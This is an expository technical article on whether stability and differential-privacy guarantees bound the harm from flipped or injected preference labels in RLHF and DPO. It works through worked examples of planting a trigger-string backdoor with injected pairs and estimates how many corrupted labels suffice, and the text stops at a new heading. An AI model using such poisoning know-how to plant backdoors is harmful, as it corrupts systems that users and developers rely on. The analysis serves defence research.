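# Can stability guarantees limit the damage from a few corrupted preference labels?

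## How preference labels shape a tuned model, and how they can be corrupted

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A preference label records one such judgement, which may come from a paid worker, a user or another language model. Preference tuning comes after pretraining on a large body of text and, usually, after fine-tuning on example answers that people wrote. Developers rely on it because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

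Some preference labels are wrong, and someone could plant wrong ones on purpose. Mathematics can partly answer how much harm a handful of bad labels among many thousands can do. Learning theory has several relevant tools, including uniform stability, a limit on how much replacing one training example can change a trained model's loss on any input. How useful such a limit is for a language model depends on the steps by which a label affects the model's answers.

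### From one comparison to the tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real comparison as its running example. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the judge preferred that answer. The dataset stores the prompt, the two answers and a single bit recording which one the judge preferred.

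A reward model turns many such bits into scores. It is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(y), for an answer y to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to the labels:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Only the difference between the two scores matters, the reward gap. A gap of 0 predicts a coin toss, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of judges will prefer y, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimizing the average log-loss over all n comparisons:

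loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

A label flip reverses the preference on an existing pair and leaves the texts alone. If g is the gap between the two answers' scores, the slope of this loss in g is σ(g) − 1 with the original label and σ(g) with the reversed one, so a flip changes the slope by exactly 1, whatever the current scores are. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build a defence on a version of this fact. If the reward model is linear in some features of the answers, a flip shifts the average training gradient by a fixed vector, the difference between the two answers' features divided by the number of comparisons, n. With 160,000 comparisons, that shift is tiny. How far it moves the finished model depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the training loss rises away from its minimum. Where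 curvature is low, a few flipped labels can move the minimum a long way.

The next step tunes the language model (the "policy") to produce answers that score well. Left to chase the score alone, the model tends to drift into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty: a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty has a closed form:

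π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ).

Take the ratio for two answers and the normalizing constant cancels:

log[π(y)/π(z)] = log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(z)] + (r(y) − r(z))/τ.

So if corrupted labels change the reward gap between two answers by Δ, they change the policy's log-odds between those answers by Δ/τ. A small τ magnifies the change. The table assumes τ = 0.1 and two answers that start with equal scores and equal probabilities.

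| Change in reward gap, Δ | Predicted share of judges who prefer y | Change in policy log-odds | Tuned model's choice of y over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 10 | 99.995% |

A reward change of 0.1 barely alters the reward model's predictions, but it shifts the tuned model's odds between two answers from even to nearly three to one. A change of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the reference model gave one answer once for every 10,000 times it gave the other, a change of that size in the rarer answer's favor would make the tuned model give it more often than the other.

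These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training runs only approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of the method from Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a penalty coefficient of 0.001. Taken literally, the formula would then magnify every change in a gap a thousandfold. But they judged that the penalty hardly mattered during most of training, so presumably the limited length of the run did more than τ to keep the model near its starting point.

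Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the closed form above for the reward, which gives r(y) = τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry log-loss removes the extra term and leaves a loss on the language model itself. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one:

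DPO loss = −log σ(τ log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − τ log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]).

The language model now serves as its own reward model, and its implicit reward gap is τ times the shift in log-odds relative to the reference, so the factor 1/τ carries over. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) note in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that the two routes end at the same policy in the ideal case. Theorists often treat them together for that reason.

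### Kinds of corruption

Plain error is the most common kind of corruption. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) list tired annotators, inattentive crowdworkers and AI judges that favour long but false answers as sources. They ran error-detecting software on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97% in HH-RLHF (the dataset from Bai and colleagues' project) and 47.77% in SHP.

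There is some reason to doubt the high figures. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 samples. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the dataset, reports 160,800 training comparisons, half that number. The software evidently rated each answer separately as good or bad, whereas the workers had only recorded which of two answers was better. In the audit, about 44% of the hand-checked "harmless" choices were harmful, and the workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. Such a label looks wrong when the chosen answer is rated on its own, even though the comparison is correct.

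Direct measurements show low agreement between judges. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants judged HH-RLHF pairs again and matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Not all of this disagreement is error, because under the Bradley–Terry model, 38% of judges would prefer the lower-scoring answer when the reward gap is 0.5. When disagreement is this common, a few hundred planted labels would be hard to find by checking which labels other people dispute.

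Independent random flips favour no particular answer and mostly shrink reward gaps towards zero. Real mistakes, however, can be systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in a consistent direction, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Software can also cause systematic errors. Wu describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset; correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

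An attacker who chooses which labels to flip is a harder case. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, give the standard definition, in which the adversary inspects the whole dataset and then sets the labels of at most αn of the n comparisons. The number of comparisons the attacker can corrupt is the corruption budget, k, and α = k/n is the corrupted fraction. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that much of the earlier work on robust preference training assumes random corruption instead, and a result proved for random flips may not hold for chosen ones. Kusaka and colleagues consider a malicious annotator, arguably the most realistic threat, who controls the label but cannot change the prompt or the answers. Each flip pushes the model along the difference between two existing texts, so this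 attacker can only select and combine pushes available in the dataset.

An attacker who injects pairs avoids that constraint, because they write the prompt and both answers and so also choose the direction in which each pair pushes the model. The new pairs can also concern prompts unlike any in the honest comparisons, where no honest label counteracts them. This makes injection the natural way to plant a trigger, a string that switches on hidden behaviour. A theorem about replacing whole comparisons also covers flips, since a flipped pair is one possible replacement, but a theorem about flips does not cover injection.

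Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of their data when they chose whom to keep working with. If that share held across 160,000 comparisons, each of these workers would have supplied an average of 6,400 labels, or 4% of the dataset. The workers were vetted mainly on the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, not on label quality, so a good writer who labelled dishonestly could have passed. A guarantee that covers one changed record is therefore far too narrow to protect against one bad annotator. Privacy researchers have also had to choose between protecting single labels and protecting everything one person contributes. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines neighbouring datasets as ones that differ in all the labels of one user, with the single label as the special case of a user who contributed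 only one.

### Kinds of damage

A bound on harm also needs a unit of harm, and the candidates are not interchangeable.

The movement of the model's parameters is the easiest change to analyze mathematically. It means little to a user by itself, but in a linear model it limits how much the rewards and the policy can change. If each answer's feature vector has length at most 1 and the reward model's parameters move by a distance d, the reward gap between two answers to any prompt can change by at most 2d, and the log-odds of the optimal policy can change by at most 2d/τ. Bounding the reward gap directly skips the first step of this conversion and applies to the specific pair of answers of interest.

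Much of the statistical theory measures average answer quality. Zhou and colleagues define this as the expected true reward of the model's answers over prompts drawn from some distribution, and they bound how far the tuned model falls below a comparison policy. This is the right quantity for a developer who worries about an assistant becoming generally worse.

A limit on the average loss of quality can fail to constrain a targeted attack. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and a theorem limits the average loss to 0.01. For a group of prompts that makes up a share q of all use, the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.01/q within the group. If q is below 1%, the permitted loss exceeds 1, so every answer in the group could be the worst possible one without breaking the limit. A planted string that occurs in one prompt in a million can lower the average by at most one millionth. Limiting the damage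 on rare prompts therefore requires a limit that holds for each prompt separately.

Label corruption can also affect aggregate measures differently. When Wu flipped 10% of HH-RLHF labels at random, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap between its rewards for preferred and rejected answers shrank.

### A reference setting, and what a useful guarantee has to state

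Guarantees from different branches of theory are hard to compare in the abstract, so it helps to fix numbers. Let n = 160,000, about the size of the HH-RLHF training set, and let τ = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used that value by default (0.5 for summarization), and Chehbouni and colleagues kept it when they ran DPO on the full dataset. The corruption budget takes three values:

- k = 1, or 0.000625% of the comparisons, the unit in which stability theory usually works;
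- k = 10, or 0.00625%;
- k = 800, or 0.5%, an eighth of what one of the prolific annotators above would have supplied.

Yang and colleagues seek three bounds that other guarantees could also adopt: one on the change in the training gradient, one on the distance between the attacked and clean models' parameters after any number of steps, and one on the KL divergence between the two models' policies. Each must hold for every set of at most K flips, so the defender has to guess only an upper limit on the number of flips, not the attacker's strategy. The bounds they prove apply to a defence that discards the K pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most. Their policy bound holds for each fixed prompt, as the rare-prompt problem requires.

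The statement must also specify its baseline. Their baseline is the model that ordinary DPO would have produced from the uncorrupted labels. A model close to this baseline can still behave badly, because even the uncorrupted labels contain all the ordinary error described above.

The bound must also be small enough to rule something out. At τ = 0.1, a proof that no reward gap moves by more than 1 still allows odds to change by a factor of 22,000. Such a bound is close to vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out almost nothing. A proof that no gap moves by more than 0.01 would hold every change in odds to about 10%. For this setting, a useful limit on how far a reward gap can move is well below 0.1.

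Whether such a number applies to a real model depends on the assumptions behind it. Yang and colleagues prove their results for log-linear policies, in which the log-odds between two answers are a linear function of the parameters, and they assume that training stays within a bounded region. Their limit on parameter movement is the gradient bound divided by a curvature constant. They acknowledge that this constant can be small, so even a tiny gradient bound can allow the parameters to move far.

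## How far k corrupted labels can move a stable learner

The curvature constant that weakens Yang and colleagues' bound plays the same role in an older theory. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) bounds how far a model's error on its training data can understate its error on new data. The bound depends on how much the trained model changes when one training example is removed. That quantity also limits what an attacker can do, although the paper does not consider attacks.

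### Uniform stability

A learning algorithm has uniform stability s if removing any one example from any training set changes the trained model's loss by at most s on every possible input. With A(S) for the model trained on dataset S:

|loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S without example i), z)| ≤ s for all S, i and z.

Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it costs at most 2s.

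The input z can be anything a person could type, including a prompt with a trigger string that no honest user has ever written. This kind of limit therefore covers backdoors, which a limit on average loss does not. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define weaker notions that average the change over random training sets and inputs. These can miss large changes on particular inputs, as their example of the nearest-neighbour rule shows. The rule gives each input the label of the closest training example. Removing one of 160,000 examples changes its answer on a random input with probability at most 1 in 160,000. Yet its uniform stability is the worst possible, because an input right next to the removed example can get a completely different answer. A backdoored model is similar, in that its behaviour barely changes on average but changes completely in one small region.

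The definition also covers every dataset S, so the bound extends from one corrupted comparison to k. If we corrupt the clean data one comparison at a time, each intermediate dataset is itself a possible training set, so each corruption moves the learner by at most 2s and the whole attack moves it by at most 2ks.

For preference labels, a bound on how much the loss can change also bounds how much the reward gap can change. If the first answer's reward exceeds the second's by g, the log-loss is −log σ(g) when the label favors the first answer and −log σ(−g) when it favors the second. The second loss minus the first is g. Uniform stability limits the change in both losses, so if each changes by at most s, the gap changes by at most 2s.

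No such limit applies to which answer scores higher. When two answers are nearly tied, a very small change in the scores can reverse their order. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one, uniform stability can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only for an algorithm that ignores its data.

The paper also notes that an algorithm that only minimizes training error is not stable in this sense. A stable algorithm has to fit the training data less closely, usually because it penalizes large parameters.

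### A bound for a linear reward model

With such a penalty the bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let the reward be linear, r(y) = θ·φ(y), with every feature vector φ(y) of length at most 1. For comparison i, let x_i be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, a vector of length at most 2. Training minimizes the average log-loss plus a penalty:

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−θ·x_i)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

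Flipping the label of comparison i changes the slope of the log-loss by exactly 1, which adds x_i to the summed gradient for every θ. So k flips shift the gradient of F by a fixed vector D of length at most 2k/n.

The penalty gives F a curvature of at least λ in every direction, which means that for any two parameter vectors a and b,

(∇F(a) − ∇F(b))·(a − b) ≥ λ‖a − b‖².

Let θ be the minimum for the clean labels and θ′ the minimum for the corrupted ones. Then ∇F(θ) = 0, and ∇F(θ′) = −D because the corrupted gradient, ∇F + D, vanishes at θ′. Substituting both gives λ‖θ′ − θ‖² ≤ ‖D‖·‖θ′ − θ‖, and therefore

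‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ 2k/(nλ).

The difference between two answers' feature vectors has length at most 2, so k corrupted labels can change the reward gap between the answers by at most 4k/(nλ) on any prompt. The table gives the values for n = 160,000, λ = 0.001 and τ = 0.1.

| Flipped labels, k | Limit on parameter movement | Limit on change in any reward gap | Limit on change in log-odds | Largest factor by which odds can change |
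|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 800 | 10 | 20 | 200 | about 10^87 |

Only the bound in the first row keeps the damage small enough for a developer to ignore. Ten flips could in principle turn even odds into 12 to 1, and for 800 flips the bound places no meaningful limit on the damage.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's general theorem for penalized learners gives a bound of the same order of magnitude. In this notation, s = 4/(nλ), hence 8/(nλ) for a replaced comparison, which is twice the figure for a flip. The figure is larger because the gradients of an old and an unrelated new comparison can each have a length close to 2 and point in opposite directions, whereas the slopes of the two versions of a flipped comparison always add up to 1. An attacker who writes whole comparisons can therefore move the learner up to twice as far as one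 who only flips labels.

A developer could tighten the bound by raising λ. To guarantee that 800 flipped labels move no gap by more than 0.1, λ would have to be at least 0.2, which is 200 times the value in the table. But a penalty that strong also weakens what the model learns from correct labels. Suppose that in all 160,000 comparisons the preferred answer scored 1 higher on the same feature and the two answers were otherwise equal. At λ = 0.001 the model would learn a gap of 5.2 and predict that 99.5% of judges would prefer the higher-scoring answer. At λ = 0.2 it would learn a gap of 1.18 and predict 76%, even though every judge in the training data had preferred that answer.

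### A feature that only the attacker's pairs contain

An upper bound can be far above what an attack achieves, so an exact calculation for one case is useful. In this case, the reward model has an added feature that detects a trigger string. The feature is 0 for every prompt without the string. When the string is present, the feature is ½ for answers that do what the attacker wants and −½ for all others. No clean comparison contains the string. The attacker replaces k comparisons with pairs whose prompts contain it. In each pair, the answer labelled as preferred does what the attacker wants, and the two answers match in every other feature.

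The training problem then splits in two. The honest comparisons do not involve the trigger feature, and the injected pairs involve nothing else, so the feature's weight w depends only on the injected pairs and the penalty. It settles where they balance:

nλw = kσ(−w).

The solution w is also the reward gap the trigger creates between an answer the attacker wants and an otherwise identical one. Each injected pair has a feature difference of 1, and the slope of its loss is at most 1 in magnitude, so the stability argument limits w to k/(nλ).

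| Injected pairs, k | Limit from the stability argument | Actual reward gap, w | Factor by which the tuned model's odds change at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 1.36 |
| 800 | 5 | 1.18 | about 130,000 |

For small k, the attack achieves half of what the bound permits because the push from each injected pair is scaled by σ(−w). A model that starts out indifferent assigns each injected pair a probability of 0.5, so each pair exerts half the maximum push. As w grows, the model assigns a higher probability to the attacker's labels and each further pair adds less, which is why 800 pairs reach 1.18 rather than 5.

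Flipping labels can move a weight almost as far as the general bound allows. Suppose a feature occurs in exactly k comparisons in the honest data, all pointing the same way, which gives it a clean weight of +w. If the attacker flips those k labels, the weight becomes −w, a change of 2w. That change is 0.0062 for one flip, against a limit of 0.00625, and 0.0615 for ten, against a limit of 0.0625. So for small k, the general bound cannot be improved much without further assumptions about the data.

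It would help to assume coverage, meaning that many honest comparisons bear on the feature under attack. If 16,000 honest comparisons, one tenth of the dataset, bear on a feature and split about evenly for and against it, each adds about a quarter to the curvature when the gap is near zero. That raises the total curvature along the feature from the penalty's 160 to about 4,160. Ten flips then move the weight by about 0.0024 and 800 flips by about 0.19, though the worst-case limits are still 0.063 and 5. Random mislabelling mostly falls on well-covered features, but an attacker with a trigger can choose a feature that no honest comparison bears on, where a planted label is strong because only the penalty limits its effect.

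In this example, 800 pairs, half a percent of the data, are enough for a working backdoor, but ten are not. The result for ten pairs depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.00001, the summed curvature would be 1.6 and ten injected pairs would create a gap of 1.32, more than 800 pairs create in the table. The model is also a drastic simplification, since a real network has no ready-made trigger feature and has to build one from what it already represents. Only experiments that plant backdoors in real models can show how well the simplification holds.

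### Whether more honest data dilutes the attack

The bound 4k/(nλ) equals 4α/λ, where α is the corrupted fraction. If λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, only this fraction matters, and collecting more honest comparisons always helps. In the trigger example with λ = 0.001, increasing the dataset from 160,000 to 16 million comparisons would reduce the gap created by the 800 injected pairs from 1.18 to 0.025.

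But λ need not stay fixed as the dataset grows. The penalty is meant to control directions in which the data are thin, so a developer with a hundred times more data has reason to weaken it. One common convention does this automatically by adding a penalty of fixed strength to the sum of the losses over comparisons, rather than to their average. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* writes the DPO loss this way, and a Bayesian with a fixed prior over θ does the same. In the notation used here, nλ is then constant, so the total number of comparisons drops out of both the bound and the trigger equation. With nλ = 160, the 800 pairs create a gap of 1.18 whether they are among 160,000 comparisons or 16 million.

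The choice of penalty therefore determines whether an attacker needs to corrupt a fixed fraction of the data, such as half a percent, or a fixed number of comparisons, such as 800, regardless of the dataset's size.

### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Most developers stop training after a limited number of gradient steps, each on one example or a small batch, rather than continuing to an exact minimum. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proves stability bounds for this procedure. Its definition of stability is based on replacing an example, so no factor of 2 is needed, and it averages over the algorithm's randomness, such as the order in which it draws examples.

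The proof follows two training runs that start from the same parameters and draw examples in the same order, on datasets that differ in one example. Write L for the largest possible length of a single example's gradient, and α_t for the size of step t. (The α with a subscript has nothing to do with the corrupted fraction.) If examples come up at random, a given step draws the differing one with probability 1/n. The two runs then take different steps and can move apart by at most 2α_tL. At all other steps they use the same example. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is a global one) and the steps are not too large, a shared step never increases the distance between the runs. Adding up the increases, and multiplying by L to get from parameters to loss, gives

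stability ≤ (2L²/n)·(α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T)

after T steps. The sum of the step sizes does the job that 1/λ did before. If the loss also has curvature of at least λ everywhere, the bound becomes 2L²/(λn) however long training runs. For the linear reward model, L is close to 2, and at λ = 0.001 this gives 0.05 per replaced comparison, the same as the earlier figure of 8/(nλ).

For one pass over the data with a constant step size a and no penalty, the n step sizes add up to na, so n cancels in the convex bound. The bound is then 2L²a for each replaced comparison, regardless of dataset size. With a = 0.01, that is 0.08 for one comparison, 0.8 for ten and 64 for 800. The gap in the trigger example doesn't depend on n either, because each injected pair raises the weight by 0.01·σ(−w) when it is processed and no honest pair ever lowers it. One pair leaves a gap of 0.005, ten leave 0.05 and 800 leave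 1.95. This is the undiluted case again, and it arises from ordinary training without an unusual choice of penalty.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, and without convexity even a shared step can drive the two runs apart. If B is the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, a step of size α_t can multiply the distance by up to 1 + α_tB. Hardt and colleagues contain this growth in two ways. They require step sizes that shrink at least as fast as c/t for some constant c. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until the differing example first comes up, which usually takes a while. By then the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1 they obtain

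stability ≤ [(1 + 1/(Bc))/(n − 1)] · (2cL²)^(1/(Bc+1)) · T^(Bc/(Bc+1)).

With Bc = 1, one pass over the data (T = n) and 2cL² = 1 for simplicity, this is about 2/√n, or 0.005 for n = 160,000. Replacing ten comparisons would then change the loss on any input by at most 0.05. Because the loss cannot exceed 1, the limit is vacuous once k reaches 200, and at k = 800 it is 4.

Even these figures make the theorem look more useful than it is, because its conditions exclude the way people train large networks. Under the schedule c/t with Bc = 1, the step sizes over a whole pass add up to about 12.6/B. A constant step of 0.1/B, which is not large, adds up to 16,000/B, more than a thousand times as much. The theorem technically covers the constant schedule if c is large enough, but then the exponent of T is almost 1 and the bound is about T/n = 1, the largest change possible. Preference tuning also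 tends to use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter separately, and the proof does not cover them.

The constants L and B are a further difficulty because they have to hold at every parameter setting that training might visit, and no one has useful values of them for a transformer with billions of parameters. Hardt and colleagues note that clipping, which shortens any gradient above a chosen length, caps L. Nothing comparable caps B. In their results, weight decay of strength μ replaces B with B − μ, which helps only when the decay is nearly as strong as the sharpest curvature in the loss.

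These results do not imply that large networks are unstable, because the non-convex proof assumes that every shared step separates the two runs at the maximum rate, which surely does not happen in real training. The proof therefore cannot be used to distinguish a network that ten bad labels barely affect from one that they change substantially.

### Stability results for preference tuning

Two papers from 2026 apply stability directly to preference tuning. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the second stage of RLHF, in which the policy is trained for high reward under a KL penalty. They assume a linear reward and policies of the matching exponential form, and prove that replacing one training example changes the penalized reward on any prompt by an amount of order 1/√n.

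However, the example they replace is a prompt. Their dataset contains no preference labels for an attacker to flip, and the algorithm has access to the true reward of every answer. In their setting, the gradient of the training objective is zero at the true reward parameters θ* for any set of prompts, so changing a prompt never moves the policy away from the truth. At worst, it leaves some directions in parameter space undetermined. They show that with enough varied prompts, θ* is, with high probability, the only stationary point in the region they consider. A flipped label, by contrast, changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize.

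Their main assumption, feature coverage, also rules out the trigger example. It requires the features of every possible prompt and answer to lie within the span of the features seen in training, except for a remainder that shrinks like 1/n. A trigger feature of size ½ that never occurs in the clean data leaves a remainder of ½. If it occurs in a single prompt, the assumption may hold, but the denominator of the bound's constant contains the smallest nonzero spread of the features twice. With the trigger in only one of n prompts, that spread is of order 1/n, so the bound no longer shrinks as the dataset grows.

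For non-convex losses, the stability guarantee from Hardt and colleagues weakens with more training steps, whereas Li and colleagues find that stability improves, because under their assumptions all stationary points are equally good and a longer run gets closer to one. The improvement is slow. After T stochastic gradient steps, their bound has a term of order T^(−1/8), which is still 0.22 after 160,000 steps, ninety times the 1/√n term. Shrinking it to the size of the 1/√n term would take n⁴ steps, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Their simulations confirm the predicted trends in problems with 24 and 32 dimensions.

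The second paper, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026), does involve labels. It uses a version of preference tuning framed as a game, in which two policies each produce an answer and a preference model gives the probability that one answer beats the other. The tuned model is the equilibrium, the policy that does best against itself once a KL penalty is included. The paper extends this approach by replacing the average outcome with risk measures that give more weight to bad outcomes.

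The stability theorem shows that the policy is stable if the preference model is. If changing one comparison changes no predicted preference by more than ζ, then the KL divergence between the equilibria before and after the change is at most (ζ/μ)², where μ measures how strongly the penalty keeps the equilibrium from moving. Without the risk adjustment, μ is the penalty coefficient τ. The theorem holds for each prompt separately, but it assumes a value for ζ rather than deriving one, so the guarantee depends on how stable the preference model is.

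Horwitz and colleagues write that a rate of 1/n is achievable for convex losses with a penalty, but that deep preference models "typically attain only" a rate of 1/√n. The slower rate is their judgement, for which they cite Hardt and colleagues. That older theorem gives 1/√n as an upper limit for one combination of step size and run length, and does not establish that deep networks trained in the usual way achieve it. Still, 1/√n is a reasonable working guess.

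With n = 160,000 and a constant of 1, ζ is 0.0025 for one changed comparison, and k changes add up to 0.0025k. The last column below uses Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on how much probability can move between answers.

| Changed comparisons, k | Limit on change in any predicted preference | Limit on KL divergence at τ = 0.1 | Most probability that can move, for any one prompt |
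|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 18% |
| 800 | 2 (vacuous) | 400 | no limit |

This would be a good guarantee for one changed comparison. For ten, it would be weak but still meaningful, since an attacker could make a bad answer to a triggered prompt appear in up to 18% of samples. Predicted preferences lie between 0 and 1, so the bound on how far they can move stops constraining them at k = 400, or 0.25% of the data. All of these limits scale with the constant, which the theory does not specify. If it were 10 instead of 1, the table's limits for ten bad labels would apply to a single one.

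A rate of 1/√n is good enough for bounding the gap between training error and test error, which is what stability theory was built to do. That gap depends on the effect of one example, and an effect of 0.0025 is small. With k corrupted labels, the bound grows to k/√n, which guarantees nothing once k reaches √n.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves a result about attacks that involves the same number. If the random draw of the training set gives the trained model a constant chance of being wrong on some input, then there is a set of on the order of √n training examples that can be altered to make the wrong decision almost certain. This holds even for learners with the better rate of 1/n. For example, if 160,000 judges compare the same two answers and each is equally likely to prefer either one, the margin will be 400 votes or less about two times in three, and slightly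 more than 200 flips will then be enough to reverse the majority. Those flips move the fitted reward gap by only about 0.005, which at τ = 0.1 changes the tuned model's odds by 5%. A system that always gives the top-scoring answer would switch answers, while one that samples its answers would hardly change.

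## What differential privacy guarantees against planted labels

The stability bounds for neural networks fail because nobody knows how sharply a large transformer's loss can curve. Differential privacy does not depend on such constants. The developer adds noise to training, and the guarantee follows from the amount of noise. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 2006 so that an organization could publish statistics, and later models, without revealing whether any one person's record was in the data.

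A randomized training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities refer only to the randomness of training. To apply the guarantee to poisoning, let D be the corrupted dataset, D′ the clean one and O the set of all models that obey a given trigger. If training on the clean data would produce such a model with probability p, one planted record can raise that probability to at most e^ε·p + δ. The inequality holds for every O, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved limits of this kind in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, against an attacker who knows the whole dataset and the training procedure but not the random numbers the procedure will draw.

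The baseline p comes from noisy training on the clean data, which may give a worse model than ordinary training. The same inequality limits the probability that the finished system gives a particular answer to a particular prompt, because sampling an answer only adds more randomness. But both this probability and p are averages over training runs. If the probability of misbehavior rises to 2%, the definition does not distinguish between every run yielding a model that misbehaves in 2% of its samples and one run in fifty yielding a model that always misbehaves.

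### Ten records, and 800

For k planted records, change the dataset one record at a time. After two changes the probability is at most e^ε(e^ε·p + δ) + δ, and after k changes it is at most

e^(kε)·p + δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) state this result, known as group privacy, in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. The stability limits grew in proportion to k, but this limit grows exponentially with k. The table uses an outcome with a probability of one in a million under clean data, and its last column assumes δ = 0.

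| Planted records, k | Factor e^(kε) at ε = 1 | Limit on the outcome's probability at ε = 1, δ = 0 | The same limit with δ = 10⁻⁵ | Largest ε that keeps the factor at or below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027% | 0.0013% | 0.69 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 2.2% | 15% | 0.069 |
| 800 | about 10^347 | no limit | no limit | 0.00087 |

At ε = 1, the guarantee no longer limits this outcome once k reaches 14. For ten records, a δ of 10⁻⁵ weakens the limit more than ε does, because the group formula multiplies δ by about 12,800. A developer who wants protection against poisoning should therefore set δ much lower. Setting δ to 10⁻⁹ reduces the limit from 15% to 2.2% and requires only modest extra noise.

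Ma and colleagues use this limit to calculate the minimum number of records an attacker needs. Suppose the attacker measures distance from the goal with a score that is never negative. With δ = 0, reducing the expected score by a factor of t takes at least (ln t)/ε records. Reducing it a thousandfold therefore takes at least 7 records at ε = 1 and 70 at ε = 0.1.

Some of the growth in the table comes from summarizing the noise in a single pair (ε, δ). A given amount of noise satisfies the definition for a curve of pairs, and the full curve gives tighter limits for groups of records. Suppose training amounts to adding Gaussian noise to a result that each record can shift by a fixed distance, with just enough noise for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A direct calculation for ten records gives a limit of 1.9% instead of 15%, but at k = 800 it gives no useful limit either. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor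 Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this kind of accounting to noisy gradient training and certifies individual predictions against a stated number of added or removed records. The experiments use small image datasets, and each certificate requires training many models to estimate how often they agree.

### From privacy to uniform stability

Differential privacy implies uniform stability for any loss between 0 and 1. The expected loss on an input z is the area under the curve Pr[loss > a] as a runs from 0 to 1. "Loss on z greater than a" is a set of outcomes, so the definition applies at every a, and integrating gives

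E[loss with D] ≤ e^ε · E[loss with D′] + δ.

Since no loss exceeds 1, rearranging shows that the two expectations differ by at most 1 − e^(−ε) + δ, and swapping D and D′ gives the same limit in the other direction. This limit establishes uniform stability as Hardt and colleagues define it, without assumptions about convexity or step sizes. Ma and colleagues use the same integral to bound the attacker's cost.

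ε = 1 is a poor stability bound. It allows one record to change the loss by 0.63, compared with 0.005 under the idealized theorem for gradient descent. Differential privacy gives a better guarantee for rare events because it limits the new probability to a multiple of the original. For example, a one-in-a-million answer can rise to one in 200 under a stability bound of 0.005, but stays below three in a million under ε = 1 with δ = 0.

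Stability does not imply differential privacy. The penalized linear reward model from the previous section is stable but deterministic. Flipping one label moves its parameters from one exact value to another, so the probability of getting the new value jumps from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows.

### What counts as one record

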